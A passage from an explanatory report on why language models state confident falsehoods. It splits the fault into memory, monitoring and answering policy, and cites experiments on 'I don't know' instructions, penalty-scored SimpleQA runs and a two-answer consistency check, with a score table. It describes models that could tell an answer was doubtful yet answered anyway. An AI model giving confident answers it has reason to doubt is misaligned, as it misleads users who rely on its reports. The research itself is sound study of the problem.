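| Memory | The model hasn't stored the fact or can't retrieve it | Supplying the fact |
| Monitoring | The model can't tell a right answer from a wrong one | Checking the answer separately |
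| Answering policy | The model could tell, but answers anyway | Instructions or rewards that favor declining |

A model that lacks a fact may make an error, but it could instead answer "I don't know." Poor memory can't be the whole problem, since Claude Opus 5.5 makes more errors than Gemini 4 Carbon despite having learned more facts.

The evidence for a fault in policy includes an experiment by Kim and colleagues on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They took questions the models had got wrong and asked each one in many different wordings. When the instructions only asked for an answer, the models made confident errors every time on 36% of these questions. When the researchers added an instruction to say "I don't know" if uncertain, that share fell to 4%, and the share on which the models expressed uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%. The fall exaggerates the benefit, because a single expression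 of uncertainty under any wording reclassifies a question. A model that declined to answer every question would also do well on this measure.

Scores that also count right answers avoid this problem. Kalai and colleagues gave 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, all since replaced by newer models, and told them how they would be scored. The models declined more often as the penalty for wrong answers rose, so instructions can change a model's policy on when to answer. But under rules equivalent to a penalty of three or nine points per wrong answer, all four scored below zero and would have done better by declining every question. Either they misjudged which of their answers were right, or the instructions didn't overcome a trained habit of answering.

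A simple check points to monitoring as part of the trouble. The researchers had each model answer twice, independently, and decline if it judged the two answers inconsistent. With a one-point penalty, the average score per question rose in all four:

| Model | Single answer | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

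The check added no facts. Comparing two answers gave the models evidence about their own reliability that they hadn't used when they answered once.

Whether the fault lies in policy or monitoring probably also depends on the name. The Bielik models readily describe strangers even though their activations distinguish those names from famous ones, which looks like a fault in policy. With a familiar name, recognition is the wrong thing to check, so the fault looks more like one in monitoring. If so, rewarding models for declining to answer should work well for strangers and poorly for familiar names, as Cheang and colleagues found with Llama 3 8B.
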